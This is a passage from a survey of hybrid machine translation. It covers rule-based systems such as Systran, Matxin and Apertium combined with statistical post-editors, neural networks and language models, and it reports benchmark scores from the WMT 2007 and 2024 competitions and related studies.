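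The post-editor never moved words over a long distance, so the output kept Systran's sentence structure. The combination took its grammar mostly from the rules and much of its vocabulary from the data, but the post-editor sometimes broke grammatical agreement that the rules had got right. It made fewer than two improvements for every degradation, whereas Systran normally accepted a change to its rules only if it brought eight.

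### Speeches, editorials and labour agreements

The National Research Council of Canada group behind the Job Bank study also added a post-editor to Systran for the 2007 translation competition. *Rule-based Translation With Statistical Phrase-based Post-editing* (Simard, Ueffing and colleagues, 2007) describes how they trained it without corrected Systran output. They ran Systran on the source side of ordinary translated text and trained the post-editor to turn Systran's output into the human translation. They used over 32 million words of parliamentary speeches and about a million words of editorials, the type of text that had surprised the teams a year earlier.

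On speeches, the combined system and a purely statistical one scored within 0.3 BLEU points of each other. On editorials, which had much less training text, the combined system scored 2.8 points higher when translating into French and 1.6 points higher into English. The rules therefore helped most where training text was scarce. In a separate experiment with increasing amounts of parliamentary text, the statistical system caught up somewhere between 100,000 and a million sentence pairs.

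Human judges were less impressed by the results on editorials. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, report how often the judges preferred each entry to a competitor's translation of the same sentence. The table compares Systran alone with the post-edited version:

| Direction and text | BLEU, Systran alone | BLEU, post-edited | Preferred, Systran alone | Preferred, post-edited |
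|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French, speeches | 23.3 | 30.1 | 35% | 51% |
| French–English, speeches | 21.1 | 31.3 | 29% | 50% |
| English–French, editorials | 24.3 | 29.0 | 63% | 49% |
| French–English, editorials | 20.2 | 26.9 | 47% | 46% |

The post-editor clearly helped on speeches. On editorials, it raised BLEU by 5 to 7 points, but the judges preferred the French without post-editing and liked the English about the same either way. Some of the BLEU gain probably came from matching the wording of the references, as in 2006. The judges did score the post-edited French slightly higher for adequacy and fluency, but they agreed with one another less often on those scales than when they ranked sentences.

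In Spanish-to-Basque translation, the benefit of combining rules with a learned model depended on how narrow the text was. *Statistical Post-Editing* (Diaz de Ilarraza, Labaka and Sarasola, 2008) combined the rule-based translator Matxin with a statistical system and trained a separate post-editor for each of two kinds of text. On labour agreements, Matxin scored 4.3 BLEU, the statistical system 12.3 and the combination 17.1. On articles from a consumer magazine, the scores were 6.8, 9.6 and 8.9, so the combination did slightly worse than the statistical system alone. Labour agreements repeat the same formulas, so a post-editor has more errors of the same kind to learn from.

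In all these experiments, the post-editor was trained on the kind of text it later corrected. The experiments show that post-editing can adapt a rule-based translator to a known domain with little effort, but they do not test whether it helps with other kinds of text. A post-editor trained on parliamentary speeches might well make a rule-based translation of a medical leaflet worse by replacing correct words with ones used in parliament.

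### Seventeen teams against Apertium

Rules can also supply the training data for a learned model. A 2024 competition tested this on three small Romance languages: Aragonese, with about 25,000 speakers in the Pyrenees; Aranese, a variety of Occitan with about 4,500 speakers in one Catalan valley; and Asturian, with about 250,000 speakers. *Findings of the WMT 2024 Shared Task Translation into Low-Resource Languages* (Sánchez-Martínez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2024) describes 87 entries from 17 teams, all translating from Spanish, with Apertium as the baseline. The test sentences came from news, children's non-fiction and a travel guide.

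| Language | Apertium's BLEU | Best entry's BLEU | Lead | Teams ranked above Apertium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aragonese | 61.1 | 63.2 | 2.1 | 4 of 15 |
| Aranese | 28.8 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 4 of 13 |
| Asturian | 17.0 | 23.2 | 6.2 | 12 of 15 |

The last column counts teams with at least one entry whose BLEU score was significantly higher than Apertium's in the organisers' test. One of the 12 teams for Asturian, the company imaxin, scored 17.6 only by adding grammar rules and dictionary entries to Apertium by hand.

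A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University had the best entry in every language. For Aragonese and Aranese, it translated a million Spanish sentences with Apertium and trained a small language model (half a billion parameters) on the results. It then trained the model further on sentences with expert translations. For Aranese, this step rewarded the model for favoring the expert's version over Apertium's, which resembles post-editing.

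Every team that ranked above Apertium in Aragonese or Aranese had used Apertium's output as training data. The networks that beat the rule-based system therefore learned much of what they knew from it. But training on more of its output was not enough to beat Apertium in every language. Sant, Bardanca and colleagues (2024), in *Training and Fine-Tuning NMT Models for Low-Resource Languages Using Apertium-Based Synthetic Corpora*, describe a network trained from scratch on synthetic text, for which Apertium translated 30 million sentences. This network beat Apertium by 1.6 points in Aragonese but trailed it in Aranese and Asturian. The team's other main system, a pretrained translation model fine-tuned on both cleaned data and synthetic text, beat Apertium in all three.

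Ponce, Gete and Etchegoyhen (2024), in *Vicomtech@WMT 2024*, show how little pretrained models could do without such help. These are BLEU scores on the development sentences, before any training for the task:

| Translating from Spanish into | Apertium | NLLB, 600 million parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aragonese | 66.0 | 7.9 | 30.4 |
| Aranese | 38.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
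| Asturian | 17.1 | 14.3 | 15.2 |

NLLB's training data included Asturian and Occitan, but not Aragonese or Aranese as such. In the other direction, into Spanish, Llama 3 was nearly as good as Apertium, scoring 64.3 against 66.2 from Aragonese and 33.1 against 34.8 from Aranese. A model trained on a lot of Spanish can apparently translate a closely related language into Spanish well before it can write that language correctly.

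Ponce and colleagues trained a network on 2.7 million sentences translated by Apertium and much smaller amounts of other text. It scored 61.1 on the Aragonese test, the same as Apertium. They also tagged Apertium's translations during training to distinguish them from the other text. The tag lowered the Aragonese score on the development sentences from 66.0 to 46.5, presumably because the network then relied more on the other, poorer data. For Aranese, the tag raised the score slightly.

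### Why the rules did so well

Rules are much easier to write for languages close to Spanish. All three languages usually put adjectives after nouns, as Spanish does, so Apertium does not need the reordering rules that it uses for English. Much of the work is replacing words and endings, which dictionaries do reliably. Basque is harder because it has a very different word order and expresses much of its grammar through endings. Matxin's low BLEU scores give some idea of how much harder it is, although BLEU scores in different languages are not directly comparable.

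The way the organisers made the test also helped Apertium. They could not afford translations from scratch for Aragonese and Aranese, so experts corrected Apertium's output instead. The changes amounted to about 26% of the words in Aragonese and 64% in Aranese. Apertium's score of 61.1 in Aragonese therefore partly reflects wording the experts had no reason to change. There was no human evaluation to check the ranking.

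Asturian is the fairer test of Apertium because professionals translated its reference sentences from English. That also explains why every system scored so low on Asturian, since a translation from Spanish will often differ in wording from one made from English. The winning entry gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model from Anthropic, the 20 most similar sentences from the development set with each request. It used no rules and finished 3.4 points ahead of the next team. But an earlier version of the Asturian test translations had been public for years, so the model may have been trained on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and current ones would probably do better in all three languages.

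Asturian also provides a rare, if imperfect, comparison of a rule-based and a neural translator on familiar and unfamiliar text. Ponce and colleagues trained a network only on sentence pairs from the web. On 3,000 test pairs from the same collection, it scored 87.4 and the rule-based Apertium scored 79.8. On the official development set, the scores were 17.2 and 17.1, so the network's lead fell from 7.6 points to 0.1.

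This is weak evidence for hand-built knowledge, although its supporters would predict the result. Both systems lost about four fifths of their score, and much of that loss must be because the official translations were made from English. The researchers also picked the 3,000 web pairs for being very close translations, which makes high scores easier to get.

### Choosing between two answers

A combined system can also keep both translators and choose between their outputs. For Aragonese and Aranese, the Shanghai team used Apertium's translation whenever its own model's translation was much longer or shorter than the Spanish. This check catches endless repetition and missing text, but not a fluent mistranslation of the right length.

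De Gibert, Aulamo and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Distillation from RBMT and NMT*, chose between rule-based and neural translations during training. They translated each training sentence with both Apertium, a rule-based system, and their own network, kept whichever version was closer to the human translation, and trained smaller networks on the results. These smaller networks were competitive with the team's larger ones and needed much less computation to run. However, none of the team's entries beat Apertium in Aragonese or Aranese.

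In 2022, Lin, Liu and Shang tried a finer method for semantic parsing, combining the English Resource Grammar with a pretrained network. For each part of the meaning representation, their program uses the network's probabilities as a rough guide to its uncertainty and gives the grammar's analysis more weight where the uncertainty is higher. If the network assigns a high probability to "we" being the subject of "fed" but similar probabilities to different attachments of "on the sofa", the grammar needs to influence only the second decision. On newspaper text and seven collections from other sources, the combination made about 35% fewer errors than either parser alone. This is the best evidence that the two kinds of system make different mistakes on unfamiliar text, though the method depends on the network's probabilities showing uncertainty where it is wrong.

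### Giving the rules to a language model

Language models can take rules as ordinary text. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues gave several models a grammar book, a word list, and example sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The best model scored 44.7 for translation into English and 45.8 for translation into Kalamang on chrF, a character-based measure of translation quality. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

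In 2024, Aycock and colleagues separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that nearly all of the benefit came from the examples. This agrees with the experiments on Dhao, where example sentences helped the editing model more than a dictionary did. A model may therefore fail to apply a rule in its prompt, whereas Apertium applies a transfer rule every time the rule's pattern matches. Newer models follow long instructions much better and might make more use of the explanations.

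In the opposite arrangement, a language model writes the rules and ordinary software applies them, as in the tests on web pages. A model could similarly draft dictionary entries for Apertium for a speaker of the language to check. This would reduce the work of extending coverage, which has always been the most laborious part of building rule systems. But the rules would have the same strengths and weaknesses as any others when the data shifts.

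The combined systems are moderate evidence that coverage and fit matter more than whether the parts are rules or learned models. Systems gained most when each part had information the other lacked, even when both parts were statistical. The Aragonese and Aranese results are also moderate evidence that hand-built knowledge helps when a language has little text, and the Asturian result is weak evidence for broad training.
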